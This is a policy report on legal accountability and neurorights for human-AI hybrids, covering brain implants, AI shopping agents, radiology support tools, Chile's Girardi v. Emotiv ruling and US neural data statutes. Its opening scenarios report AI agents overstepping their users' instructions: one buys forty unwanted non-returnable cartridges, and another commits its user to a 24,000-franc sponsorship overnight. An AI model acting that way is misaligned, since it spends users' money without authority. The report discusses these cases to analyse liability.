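# Rights and accountability for human-AI hybrid agents in law and policy

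## Three ways people and AI systems act together, and the legal questions they raise

A human-AI hybrid is a person and an AI system whose contributions to a decision or act are hard to separate. Examples include a paralysed person who moves a machine with the help of an implant, a user whose software shops on their instructions, and a doctor who adopts a medical program's advice. Most rules on blame, compensation and contract assume one person who knew roughly what they were doing and could have done otherwise. In each of these hybrids, some of the knowledge and control lies in software that somebody else built, and courts and lawmakers have to decide how much that should matter.

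### Three scenarios

A man with paralysed arms uses a brain-computer interface (BCI), a system that turns nervous system activity into commands for a computer or machine. Electrodes inside his skull record the activity, and an AI model interprets it. When he imagines reaching for a cup, the model works out a direction, and a second program uses a camera view of the table to infer that he wants the cup. A robotic arm then completes the reach faster than he could have steered it. A visitor leans in at the same moment, and the arm breaks her wrist.

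The accident is invented, but the technologies in it exist. Researchers at UC San Francisco enabled a paralysed man to grasp, move and drop objects with a robotic arm, as Marks reported for the university. An AI model adjusted to small changes in his brain activity, and the device worked for seven months without recalibration, compared with a day or two for earlier devices. The camera-fed helper comes from a different project, which used a wearable device and required no surgery, according to UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025). Carle Illinois College of Medicine's *AI-Powered Co-pilot Offers New Autonomy for People with Paralysis* reports that the program infers intent from the video feed, the task, the user's earlier commands and the current brain signal. In a cursor test, it raised the performance of participants with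 spinal cord injuries nearly fourfold.

In the next scenario, a woman asks an AI agent, software that pursues a person's goal by choosing and carrying out steps itself, to buy ink for her printer. Overnight, it logs in to her account at a shop and orders forty non-returnable cartridges for a different printer. She finds the charge in the morning. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) recounts a real case. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos, then went to sleep. By morning, it had agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs.

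The last and most ordinary way is the centaur workflow, in which a person and an AI system share a task and the person approves or signs the result. For example, a radiologist reads chest scans with the help of an AI system her hospital has bought. The system labels a spot as harmless. She looks, agrees and signs the report, and months later the patient learns that the spot was a tumour. The signed report looks the same whether she made the same mistake independently or showed automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

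Several parties might be held accountable for each result, including the deployer, the organisation or professional that puts an AI system to use, as distinct from its developer.

| Scenario | Who might answer | What they controlled | What they could foresee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotic arm | The user | The wish to reach; using the arm near other people | That the arm sometimes errs |
| | The surgeon and the clinic (deployer) | Placement, settings, training of the user | Known side effects and failures |
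| | The maker of the implant or arm | Speed and force limits, an emergency stop | Collisions with bystanders in general |
| | The developer of the AI software | When the software takes over from the user | Wrong guesses about intent in general |
| Wrong goods | The shopper | The instruction, access to her account | Mistaken orders in general |
| | The company offering the AI agent (deployer) | Spending caps, requests for confirmation | That vague instructions produce wrong orders |
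| | The developer of the underlying model | Training and testing | Rough error rates |
| | The shop | Its returns policy, its checks on orders | That software may order by mistake |
| Mistaken report | The radiologist | Her own reading and her signature | Missed tumours, if she knows the system's record |
| | The hospital (deployer) | The choice of system, her workload | That hurried readers lean on advice |
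| | The developer | Accuracy, how the screen shows doubt | The kinds of scan the system reads badly |

Almost everyone involved could foresee that some errors would occur, but hardly anyone could foresee the particular error. The person best placed to stop it, such as the radiologist, is often not the person who made it likely.

### Types of neural implant

A neural implant is a device placed in or on the nervous system that records its activity, stimulates it, or both. *Ethical Guidance for Investigational Implantable Neural Device Studies* sorts implants by location. Deep brain stimulators, BCIs and spinal cord stimulators work on the central nervous system, while cochlear implants and vagus nerve stimulators work on the peripheral nerves. For questions of responsibility, it is more useful to sort implants by whether they record brain activity or stimulate the brain, and by how much they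 decide by themselves.

Conventional deep brain stimulation, which doctors have long used for Parkinson's disease, sends steady pulses to a fixed target without measuring the patient's brain activity. In closed-loop stimulation, the device measures brain activity and automatically adjusts the stimulation in response. *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* (Mavrych, Bolgova and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard example, in which the device monitors a rhythm of 13 to 30 cycles a second deep in the brain. This rhythm tracks how badly Parkinson's disease is impairing movement, and the device changes its output as the rhythm changes.

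Other implants read brain signals. The NEO, from the Shanghai company Neuracle, picks up signals from the brain's protective outer layer when a patient thinks about moving a hand, and uses them to drive a robotic glove. Chinese regulators approved it on 13 March 2026 after a trial in 32 patients, and China Daily's *BCI implant offers hope to paralyzed patients* (2026) describes it as the first commercially approved implant of its kind. In the United States, Neuralink's implant remains experimental. *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* (Silverman, 2026) reports the company's November 2026 announcement that the Food and Drug Administration had allowed a pivotal trial, the late-stage study that could support an application to sell the device.

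Speech implants also read brain activity, relying heavily on AI models to turn attempted speech into text or a synthetic voice. Mavrych and colleagues cite one participant whose system got 97.5% of words right, from a vocabulary of 125,000, over more than eight months. Another participant's system produced 78 words a minute, with about a quarter of them wrong. Bidirectional BCIs both decode intended movement and stimulate the brain to return a sense of touch. Much of this evidence comes from single patients, so the accuracy figures show that these devices can work but are weak evidence of how often they will. The US Government Accountability Office's *On the Horizon* (2026) notes that neural implants are available only for certain medical needs, so healthy people cannot buy them.

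### The legal tools

Attribution is the legal step of treating an act as a particular person's act. It usually goes unnoticed because it is clear who acted, as when someone signs a cheque. When a person and an AI system act together, attribution has to be argued. For example, it is unclear whether the shopper ordered forty cartridges, or whether the man with the implant struck the visitor or only reached for a cup.

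Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. A court asks what a sensible person in the same position would have done, and whether harm was a foreseeable result of doing less. For the radiologist, the nearest existing rule covers professionals who take advice from human specialists. According to Yao, these professionals must use their own judgement, catch obvious errors and ask when the advice is unclear, but liability can move back to the adviser if the adviser hid doubts or presented guesses as fact. The hospital faces questions about how it chose, tested and monitored the system, and about human oversight, meaning a person's power and duty to monitor, correct or override the system. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects the standard of care in the United States to change quickly, so light oversight that looks reasonable now may count as careless later.

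Strict liability, which is liability for harm without proof of fault, matters here because it lets an injured person recover without showing that anyone could have foreseen the accident. Product liability, the liability of makers and sellers for defective products, is partly strict. In practice, however, a defective design claim often depends on whether a safer design was feasible, and a missing warning claim on what the maker should have disclosed. Both questions resemble those in negligence cases. The robotic arm is clearly a product, but the AI agent is harder to classify because courts developed this law around physical goods.

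Vicarious liability makes one person, such as an employer, liable for a wrong committed by another. If the radiologist is an employee and was careless, the hospital pays even if its managers did nothing wrong. However, an employer is generally not liable for the acts of an employee who has abandoned the job for their own purposes. Someone who hires an independent contractor, specifying the result but not the method, is also generally not liable for the contractor's carelessness.

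A legal agent is a person who has agreed to act for another person, the principal, under the principal's control, and who can legally bind the principal. The agent's authority can come from an instruction, a pattern of past dealings, or conduct by the principal that led an outsider reasonably to believe the agent had authority. A principal who knowingly keeps the benefit of an unauthorised deal may ratify it, as the shopper might if she found a use for the cartridges. Software cannot agree to anything in the ordinary sense, so it is disputed whether an AI agent can be a legal agent.

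Legal personhood is the capacity to hold rights and owe duties in one's own name, as humans and companies do. Frankfurt Kurnit think courts are unlikely to extend it to AI agents, which cannot pay damages or appear in court, though some scholars have proposed versions of it. For now, a human or an organisation must pay any damages. The businesses involved can agree among themselves who reimburses whom, but those contracts do not bind the injured person.

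### The responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argued that learning machines would cause harms for which nobody could justly be blamed. It starts from the familiar view that people are responsible only if they know the relevant facts and can freely choose among alternatives in light of them. With ordinary machines, the operating manual determines who meets these conditions. It specifies what the machine will do, so an operator who follows it takes over control and responsibility from the manufacturer. If the machine does something else, responsibility returns to the manufacturer. In Matthias's example, someone who burns their house down with a candle is to blame, but the manufacturer is to blame if the candle explodes.

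Nobody can write a manual that fully describes how a machine will behave if it keeps learning after its sale. Matthias imagines an adaptive lift that strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour and makes him miss a meeting. The lift had changed its own settings to suit the traffic in the building, so the manufacturer could neither predict nor prevent what it did. Better programming will not remove such errors, because a system that learns by trial and error must make some. A responsibility gap is a harm for which nobody meets the usual conditions of blame, because nobody controlled or foresaw it. Matthias thought society would have to face the gap or give up such machines, and he did not think giving them up was realistic.

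This goes too far as a claim about law. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, but courts can order compensation without blame under strict liability, and Matthias concedes that insurance and taxation already spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. The gap is a more serious problem for punishment and for negligence. Even in negligence, much depends on how broadly a court defines what had to be foreseeable. Yao discusses the argument that courts need only ask whether failures of this general type were foreseeable, and accepts that it can establish a duty of care. But the argument does not divide fault among several parties, since the table above suggests that nearly all of them could foresee errors in general.

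Hybrids complicate responsibility because a person is present. Matthias considered a system that identifies lung cancer cells and rejected the idea of having an expert check each diagnosis, arguing that nobody would need the machine if experts were available. In radiology, however, the expert now works alongside the software and signs the diagnosis. A signature does not always close the responsibility gap, because, as Matthias also pointed out, supervision fails when the machine has information its supervisor lacks or works too fast to follow. *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of human oversight, likewise ties moral responsibility to a causal condition and a knowledge condition, and warns that overseers can end up as scapegoats. The law can therefore err by finding nobody to blame, or by blaming the nearest human for something that person could not have prevented.

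How much control a user has over an implant-driven device depends on its design. According to *Brain-Computer Interfaces (BCIs) for daily activities*, shared-control designs range from steering by brain signals alone to only setting a goal, and giving the machine more control can reduce the user's effort without loss of accuracy. That is a good reason to do it, but it also leaves the user with less say over any particular movement. Tracing a command to the user's brain does not settle whether the user controlled the action, because, as *AI as IA* (2025) notes, an "automatic" thought over which the person had little control might have triggered it. Most people can imagine shoving a rude stranger without doing it, but a device that acts on the thought takes away their chance to hold back.

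Implants that stimulate the brain raise a harder problem because they may change what the person wants. In Scientific American's *It's Not My Fault, My Brain Implant Made Me Do It*, a neuroethicist and a legal expert describe Mr. B, who developed a taste for Johnny Cash under deep brain stimulation and lost it whenever the device was off. They also imagine a driver, Ms. Q, who swerves into a bus stop on an urge she felt as her implant malfunctioned. One can hold that the implant caused the urge and that she is still liable for acting on it, particularly if she knew of the risk, but reduce her punishment. When a closed-loop device makes a poor treatment decision, *Closed-loop neuromodulation* lists the prescribing clinician, the manufacturer and the algorithm's designer as parties who could also be held responsible, without choosing among them.

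### Burdens and rights

All of this concerns who bears the burden, such as paying damages, losing a licence, going to prison or having to keep the cartridges. Who holds the rights is a separate question. For example, the shopper may be free to delegate her purchases to software, and to insist that shops deal with it, and still have to pay for what it buys.

Implant users have the most at stake. *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders* distinguishes mental privacy, which concerns access to brain data, from mental integrity, the capacity to keep control of one's own thoughts, behaviour and mental states. A device can threaten mental integrity even when it works as designed. Neurorights are proposed or enacted rights that protect the mind and brain from intrusion, manipulation and misuse of brain data. Users also have an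 interest in keeping the device. Tu (2026), in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, lists the loss of functions that participants may depend on among the harms reported in studies. When an AI model supplies some of the words in a sentence produced by a speech implant, *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) treats both the user's ownership of that speech and moral responsibility for it as unresolved.

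Rights and burdens can also conflict. The recording of the man's brain activity may be the best evidence that the software, rather than the man, moved the robotic arm towards the visitor, but a right to mental privacy would let him withhold it. He might waive that right to defend himself. It is much less clear whether the visitor or the manufacturer could demand the recording.

Four kinds of evidence bear on these questions. A statute shows what a legislature has required and of whom, but not whether people comply or how judges will resolve what the text leaves open. California's AB 316, for example, stops defendants from pleading that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, but does not settle how to divide the loss among them. Court outcomes show what happened to real parties on particular facts, but many disputes settle and many rulings bind only a few courts. Experiments can test common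 legal assumptions, such as whether a person told to supervise a system notices its mistakes. They can also record how people assign blame. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants' causal judgements ran counter to the responsibility gap. This finding is informative about jurors, but it does not make the judgements just. Legal analysis can show which answers fit existing principles and which would require new law, but an answer remains a proposal until a court or legislature adopts it.

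## Neurorights in constitutions and international instruments

### The founding lists

The campaign for neurorights dates largely from 2017. As *Neurotechnologies in the AI Act* recounts, Ienca and Andorno, and separately Yuste and colleagues, found existing international law too weak to protect the mind and called for new human rights. Both groups wanted to protect neural data, meaning information from measuring nervous system activity. They also wanted to protect agency, which in this debate means a person's control over their own choices and acts and is unrelated to legal agents.

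Ienca and Andorno proposed four rights, including cognitive liberty and mental privacy. They defended a narrow form of cognitive liberty, the right to refuse coercive uses of neurotechnology. Mental privacy protects the brain information that a device records, including signals the person does not consciously control. They wanted more than ordinary privacy because people can usually choose what to tell others, but a headset picks up brain activity before its wearer has made that choice.

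Mental integrity, as they defined it, is violated only if someone directly manipulates a person's neural signals without informed consent and causes physical or psychological harm. Psychological continuity protects a person's habitual thoughts, preferences and choices from alteration by others, and requires no proof of harm. An advertiser who secretly used brain stimulation to make people like a product could violate this right without harming them.

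Consent limits both of these rights. Mr. B, who liked Johnny Cash only when his stimulator was on, was a patient in treatment, not the victim of an intruder. The man with the robotic arm wants software to complete his movements. Ienca and Andorno left criminal law and tort law (the law of compensation for wrongs) to decide how a personality change affects a person's liability.

Yuste and colleagues began with four concerns: privacy and consent, agency and identity, the augmentation of human abilities, and bias. The Neurorights Foundation, which Yuste chairs, later turned these into five rights.

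| Right | Proposed by | What it would protect | Mainly about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental privacy | Both | Brain information, against access and sharing without consent | Data |
| Cognitive liberty | Ienca and Andorno | The freedom to refuse neurotechnology | Agency |
| Mental integrity | Ienca and Andorno | The brain, against harmful interference without consent | Agency |
| Psychological continuity | Ienca and Andorno | Personality and preferences, against alteration by others | Agency |
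| Personal identity | Neurorights Foundation | The sense of self, against disruption by technology | Agency |
| Free will | Neurorights Foundation | Decisions, against outside control through neurotechnology | Agency |
| Fair access to augmentation | Neurorights Foundation | Equal chances to use enhancing devices | Equality |
| Protection from bias | Neurorights Foundation | People whom algorithms would treat unfairly | Equality |

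Of the neurorights, the right to free will is the most relevant to human-AI hybrids and the hardest to apply. Friends, adverts and medicines all influence decisions, so a court would need a test of how much influence is too much. Shared control makes that test harder to write, because the same device that limits a user's control over a movement also makes the movement possible.

### Chile's amendment

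Chile put part of this programme into its constitution in October 2021, when Law 21.383 amended article 19, number 1, which protects life and personal integrity. Stanford Law School's *Even Chile’s Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone* explains that scientific and technological development must now serve people and respect their physical and psychic integrity. Legislation must also give special protection to “brain activity” and “the information derived from it”.

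The reference to psychic integrity could support a claim against someone who manipulated a person's brain. However, the amendment contains no separate right to free will and does not assign responsibility for acts that a person and a machine perform together. Its most specific wording concerns brain activity and information, but even for these it provides for no regulator or remedy.

Those details depend on a separate neuroprotection bill, Boletín 13.828-19, which would add rules on neurorights and neurotechnology research. The Senate has passed the bill, and in April 2026 it was before the Chamber of Deputies, where a committee had scheduled a session to hear experts, including Yuste.

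### Girardi v. Emotiv

Guido Girardi, a former senator and one of the politicians who had proposed the amendment, brought the first important case under it. He had bought an Insight, a wireless consumer headset from the San Francisco company Emotiv that records the brain's electrical activity through sensors on the head. According to SCJN's *Rol N° 105.065-2023 GIRARDI/EMOTIV INC* (2025), a case summary from Mexico's Supreme Court, Girardi opened an account on Emotiv's cloud service and recorded his brain activity under a free licence. Only customers with the paid “PRO” licence could export their recordings, so Emotiv held his brain data and he could not export it.

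He sued Emotiv in April 2022. According to OlarteMoure's *Historic data protection ruling*, he alleged that the company had not obtained informed consent, did not let users delete their data and had not kept the data safe. Rodriguez Astudillo's *Tratamiento de los Neurodatos en Chile* notes that the Santiago Court of Appeals rejected his claim. On 9 August 2023 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision.

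The Supreme Court held that storing and commercialising Girardi's brain data violated his physical and psychic integrity and his privacy. It ordered Emotiv to delete, without further procedure, everything linked to his use of the headset. It also told Chile's public health authority and customs service to use their powers to make the device's sale, use and data handling comply with Chilean law. *La deferencia judicial a las agencias expertas* (Bravo Alliende, 2024) discusses this part of the ruling as a matter of judicial deference to expert agencies.

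The Chilean court's finding on integrity is surprising because Girardi complained about what Emotiv did with recordings, and nobody had altered his brain. Under Ienca and Andorno's definition, which requires manipulation of neural signals, he would have had a claim about mental privacy but none about mental integrity. The court used integrity more broadly, to cover what a company does with brain data after collecting it. That helps claimants, but it makes it harder to distinguish reading a brain from changing one, which matters when the question is whether a device influenced what its user did.

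The court's decision to defer to the agencies did not work well either. In 2024 the health authority concluded that the Insight was not a medical device, because Emotiv marketed it for research and personal use and not for diagnosis or treatment. The headset therefore fell outside the authority's ordinary jurisdiction.

The ruling also left open how the law should treat inferences. Emotiv's software turns raw signals into performance scores, and it can detect facial expressions and carry out "mental commands". According to Stanford Law School's analysis, the decision is clear about stored recordings but unclear about the scores and profiles that software derives from them. The court had no reason to consider responsibility for acts, so if a mental command switched on a heater and started a fire, *Girardi v. Emotiv* would not help a judge decide whether switching it on was the wearer's act.

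Yuste told the Thomson Reuters Foundation that the decision was “a real foot in the door for future brain jurisprudence”. Lawmakers elsewhere in Latin America were considering similar proposals at the time. Several US states have since protected neural data through ordinary statutes.

### UNESCO's Recommendation

The broadest international text is UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology. According to a guide from the Canadian, German and British national commissions for UNESCO, the organisation's 194 member states adopted it on 11 November 2025. Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics* dates the adoption to 12 November, which Smedley (2025) gives as the day the Recommendation entered into force. It is the first global framework but not the first international one, since the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD),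 a much smaller group of mostly rich countries, adopted a recommendation on neurotechnology in 2019.

Although the Recommendation has "entered into force", it does not legally bind states or companies. Regulators could still cite it when they enforce existing privacy law, and legislators could copy from it. According to Inside Privacy, the EU's AI Act drew partly on UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI.

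UNESCO's members went further than Chile on both data and manipulation. Their text covers neural data and other measurements that could reveal a mental state, such as eye movements, variations in heart rate and skin conductance. This closes a loophole, since a company with a good AI model may be able to guess a person's mood without measuring the brain.

Under the Recommendation, states should prohibit the use of neural data for manipulation in recommender systems (software that selects what a user sees), restrict its use for nudging, and ban marketing through neurotechnology while people sleep. The Recommendation is weaker on closed-loop environments, such as a game that changes in response to the player's brain signals, where states should address the ethical and human rights questions these raise. Yet influence is hardest to detect in a closed loop, because the system and the person keep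 responding to each other.

The provisions on work come closer to addressing control. Under them, employers should deploy neurotechnology only after consulting workers and deciding jointly with them, and each worker should be free to opt in and later opt out. These conditions protect the choice to use a device, but they do not settle who is at fault when a tired driver ignores a fatigue monitor or relies on one that fails to sound an alarm.

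Responsibility appears mainly as a general principle that everyone involved in the life cycle of a neurotechnology should be transparent about their activities and should anticipate and address potential harms. This is of limited use to an injured person, because the surgeon, the manufacturer and the developer of the AI software could each accept the principle and still argue that one of the others should pay.

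### Brain evidence and the UN Secretary-General's report

UN Secretary-General António Guterres addressed neurotechnology in the administration of justice in a report to the General Assembly (A/81/351), dated 27 August 2026. Its recommendations do not bind governments. Inside BCI's *UN Secretary-General recommends banning coercive use of neurotechnology in justice systems* (2026) reports that police in India have used a brainwave test called BEOS since the 2000s. A suspect wears a headset and listens to statements about a crime while software looks for signs that the suspect experienced the events described. India's Supreme Court held in 2010 that compulsory use of a related test breaches the protection against self-incrimination. Voluntary testing remains legal, and some suspects ask for BEOS in the hope of clearing their names.

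Guterres recommends that states prohibit compulsory or coercive neurotechnology in justice systems. The ban would cover lie detection, predictive uses, software that claims to decode thoughts, intentions or memories, and neuromodulation (altering nervous system activity). He also recommends that states prohibit neurotechnology as a means of social control. He says any consent must be explicit, revocable and given with access to an independent lawyer, and should be held to the highest evidentiary standards because police stations and prisons are coercive.

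The report describes AI as a source of added risk. Global Issues' *Could your brain data be used against you?* (2026) reports a warning that data from gaming and wellness devices could reach governments or courts without adequate recognition of its sensitivity. Guterres also objects to treating brain signals as “direct indicators of thoughts, intentions or truthfulness”.

That objection applies to the broken wrist. The man with the robotic arm may want to produce his implant's log to show that he never meant to reach towards the visitor. But a log of decoded commands records an AI model's interpretation of his brain activity, which may be wrong for the same reason that the arm went wrong. Guterres wants independent scientific review of brain-derived evidence, including its known limitations and its suitability for the person and the context. A court could admit the log under that standard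 without treating it as proof of intention. Canadian courts already work in roughly this way. They consider neuroscientific evidence in criminal and civil cases but do not treat it as determinative, according to the University of Ottawa's *UN report cites Professor Jennifer Chandler’s research on neuroscientific evidence in law*.

Guterres asks states to urge neurotechnology companies to carry out human rights due diligence, which means looking for and reducing the harm their products may do to people's rights. The request resembles a duty of care but creates no claim for damages.

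### Data roles and infrastructure

The OECD's October 2026 paper on the governance of neural data offers non-binding policy advice. According to LaCasse's *New OECD report examines neural data governance issues*, it draws on a study of 16 neurotechnology firms in six OECD countries. The firms generally distinguished physiological data, non-physiological data, ancillary data such as device metadata, and inferred data, which can include an AI model's conclusions about a person's emotions. *Girardi v. Emotiv* left the category of inferred data unclear, and most of the firms wanted greater clarity about how the law classifies neural data.

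On responsibility, the paper mainly recommends that states clarify who is the controller and who is the processor. In data protection law, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles it on the controller's behalf. With those roles settled, an implant user would know whom to ask for a copy of a recording, but it would still be unclear who pays for an injury, even though the same recording may be needed to prove the claim. On AI, OECD analyst Christina Michelakaki said that adaptive systems face regulatory and legal uncertainty and that technology is moving faster than guidance.

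Sixteen firms are a small sample, but one finding fits the Chilean experience. Jared Genser, outside counsel to the Neurorights Foundation, noted that the companies reported dealing with medical device regulators, while almost none reported dealing with data protection authorities. A consumer headset that falls outside medical regulation may therefore come from an industry with little experience with other regulators.

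The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission, considers data protection too narrow a frame. Its Statement of 8 September 2026, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Governing neuro-AI*, is independent advice with no legal force. The Group focuses on "neuro-AI infrastructures", meaning the devices, data pipelines, models, cloud services, business practices and institutions that together collect and use neural data. Such systems could infer hidden mental states, personalise their influence and shape a person's thinking through continuous feedback.

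The Group concedes that many of these abilities remain unevenly developed, and it asks for governance in proportion to both present and plausible future abilities. Its concern about feedback is well placed, because a privacy rule can stop a company from selling a recording but does little about a device that uses the recording only to influence the person it came from. But if influence comes from a whole infrastructure, as the wider frame suggests, it becomes harder to identify the one company whose decision caused a particular harm.

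### Whether new rights are needed

Critics of neurorights hold that existing human rights law is sufficient. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the European Convention on Human Rights protect privacy. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights explicitly protects “physical and mental integrity”. International law also treats freedom of thought as absolute, so no public interest can justify violating it. These critics think judges should apply these rights to brain devices, much as they applied the right to privacy to telephones.

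Official opinion has moved towards the critics of new rights. *Neurotechnologies in the AI Act* cites the legal scholar Bublitz for the view that the debate is coming to an end, and lists UN and European bodies that saw no evident need for new rights. The UN Human Rights Council Advisory Committee's *Impact, opportunities and challenges of neurotechnology* classifies the dangers under familiar rights, including freedom of thought, privacy, personal integrity and fair trial. The Neurorights Foundation has also changed its position. Its officers Genser, Herrmann and Yuste were still writing about gaps in the law in *International Human Rights Protection Gaps in the Age of Neurotechnology* (2022). The Foundation has since removed from its website the mission statement that called for new human rights, and its *Advocacy* page now refers to the need to “clarify and further interpret international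 law”.

New neurorights could reduce protection. Once a legislature creates a right to mental privacy, a company can argue that the older right to privacy never covered brain data. A new right may also be weaker than an old one. Ienca and Andorno accepted that mental privacy and mental integrity might have exceptions, whereas freedom of thought has none.

Defenders of neurorights reply that the older rights were drafted for other dangers. The Charter's article on integrity covers medical consent, trade in body parts, eugenics and cloning, but does not mention neurotechnology. Ordinary privacy law also tends to protect information about a person after it is collected, but brain data is hard to separate from the brain activity that produces it.

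*Girardi v. Emotiv* offers some support to each side. Some commentators argue that ordinary privacy and data protection law could have supported much of the result, and they are probably right about the deletion order. According to Stanford Law School's analysis, however, the amendment differs from those laws by giving information derived from brain activity its own constitutional status. That status could matter when a legislature passes a weak data law, or when a company claims that a score is its own product and no longer the user's data. No similar case has tested the rights that concern agency. The Chilean case was about recordings, so it is poor evidence for or against a right to free will.

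A middle position is to define neurorights within existing rights. TechEthos (2023), an EU-funded research project, recommended defining them within the EU's fundamental rights framework and clarifying the status of neural data under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. In *Brain-Computer Interfaces (BCIs)*, the European Institute of Bioethics likewise asks the EU to reconsider the scope of its fundamental rights so that they include neurorights and "identity integrity". This approach seems the most promising because what a right is called matters less than whether courts can apply its definition.

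Which existing right applies can still determine whether a court may order someone to hand over an implant's recording. Suppose the visitor with the broken wrist asks a court for the recording from the man's implant. If the recording is private information, a judge can weigh his privacy against her need for evidence and may order him to hand it over. If it is part of his thoughts, and freedom of thought is absolute, the judge cannot weigh her need against it. A log of attempted arm movements looks more like private information. A log from a speech implant that picked up words he never meant to say would be much harder to classify.

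## Neural data and neurorights statutes in the United States

American legislators have mostly dealt with neurotechnology by adding a phrase to an existing privacy law. Six states now include neural data in the personal information that companies must handle with extra care. Vermont has also declared a list of neurological rights, and California has restricted what employers may collect.

Federal law offers less protection. Antonopoulos notes in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* that the United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can pursue companies that handle neural data unfairly or deceptively. But it must apply those tests case by case and cannot directly regulate medical devices.

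According to CSIS's *When Thought Becomes Data*, the MIND Act, a bill in Congress, would require the FTC to report on what further powers it needs, good practice for companies, and gaps in existing laws such as HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. The bill itself would not give companies any new duties, which would depend on someone acting on the report. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in January 2027.

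### The six state privacy laws

Vermont became the fifth state to classify neural data as sensitive when its governor signed S.71 in June 2026, according to *From Maple to Mind Taps*, a client note from the law firm Cooley. Delaware followed in September. *State Neural Data Laws, Summer 2025* (Spivack and Victory, 2025) describes the duties under the four older laws. Future of Privacy Forum's *Perseverance Pays Off for Vermont Privacy Efforts* covers Vermont. The main accounts of Delaware's law are the governor's announcement, *Governor Meyer Signed Historic Data Privacy Legislation, Protecting Delaware Residents and Businesses* (Delaware News, 2026), and the privacy group EPIC's *Delaware Testimony in Support of H.B. 380*.

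| Law | Start date | What counts | Consent rule | Who must comply | Main enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado HB24-1058 | 7 August 2024 | Central or peripheral nervous system data, if used to identify someone | Consent first, renewed after 24 months without contact | Businesses and nonprofits with data on over 100,000 people, or 25,000 if they gain from selling it | Attorney general and district attorneys |
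| California SB 1223 | 1 January 2025 | Central or peripheral data, but not data inferred from non-neural information | No prior consent; consumers may limit some uses | For-profit businesses above size thresholds | Privacy agency and attorney general |
| Montana SB 163 | 1 October 2025 | Central or peripheral data, but not physical effects such as pupil dilation | Express consent, and again for transfers, research, marketing or sale | Possibly only companies that handle genetic data or sell genetic tests | Attorney general |
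| Connecticut SB 1295 | 1 July 2026 (most sections) | Central data only | Consent, with a test of reasonable necessity; consent to sell | Any business that controls sensitive data | Attorney general |
| Delaware HB 380 | 1 January 2027 | Neural data, and inferences used to reveal a sensitive category | Consent first; stricter conditions for sale | Businesses with data on 10,000 people, or 5,000 if sales bring in over 20% of revenue | Attorney general |
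| Vermont S.71 | 1 January 2028 | Central data only | Consent and reasonable necessity; separate consent to sell | Businesses with sensitive data on 3,000 people, among others | Attorney general |

Other states may join them. Cooley (2026) found nine neural data bills in six states in the first six weeks of the year, including bills in Alabama, Illinois, New York and Virginia.

### What counts as neural data

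Connecticut and Vermont count only measurements of the central nervous system, meaning the brain and spinal cord, as neural data. A headband that records brainwaves therefore produces neural data in those states, but a wristband that reads nerve signals in the arm to let its wearer move a cursor with a twitch of a finger does not. The nerves in the arm belong to the peripheral nervous system, which connects the brain and spinal cord to the rest of the body.

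California, Colorado and Montana also include the peripheral nervous system, so the wristband's signals fit their definitions, but each law has a further condition that the wristband might not meet. California gives sensitive information extra protection only when a business uses it to infer something about the consumer, and the wristband can move a cursor without inferring anything about the wearer's character or health. Colorado's law applies only to data that a company uses, or intends to use, to identify someone. Victory (2025), in *The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem*, doubts that this covers many consumer products, because companies do not currently use neural data for identification. Colorado's law would cover the wristband's data if the device unlocked a phone by recognising its owner's nerve signals.

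Montana's problem looks like a drafting mistake. Legislators added "neurotechnology data" to a genetic privacy law without changing its list of regulated entities. Read literally, the law imposes no duties on a company that sells wristbands and handles no genetic data. Montana also excludes "motor activity", and a manufacturer whose sensors pick up the muscle's response could argue that they measure only that. So although the wristband fits the definition in three states, its data may get no extra protection in any of them when the wristband is used only to move a cursor.

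California excludes data inferred from non-neural information, and Montana excludes the physical effects of neural activity. These exclusions would cover an app's estimate of its user's mood from heart rate, breathing, perspiration and speech. Victory objects that such an estimate can reveal as much as a brain recording, or more. But legislators had a reason for the exclusions, because typing also depends on signals from the brain to the hands, and without some limit all keyboard input would count as neural data.

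Delaware takes a broader approach, treating an inference as sensitive when a company uses it to "reveal or identify" a sensitive category. A guess about a health condition could therefore qualify, whatever data it came from. A guess that someone is bored is harder to classify, because boredom is a mental state but not itself a measurement of the nervous system.

Stanford Law School's *What Are Neural Data?* (2024) predicted that testing the limits of California's and Colorado's new rules would be contentious, and the definitions adopted since then have added more limits to test.

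### Consent, exemptions and enforcement

Colorado requires companies to obtain consent before processing neural data, and to delete or anonymise the data within a reasonable time if the user withdraws consent. California lets companies process neural data without asking first, so consumers who want to limit certain uses must tell the company.

Vermont requires consent, and the processing must also be reasonably necessary for the purpose for which the data were collected. According to Cooley, consent alone therefore does not permit every use. A company that records brainwaves for a meditation app could not later use them for advertising just because the customer agreed to the recording. Cooley considers it unsettled whether the company could train its own AI models on the recordings to improve the app. The Future of Privacy Forum lists an exception for internal use of data to improve products,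 which should help the company, but a court would still have to decide how broadly it applies. The answer matters for closed-loop and shared-control devices because much of their value comes from adapting to their users.

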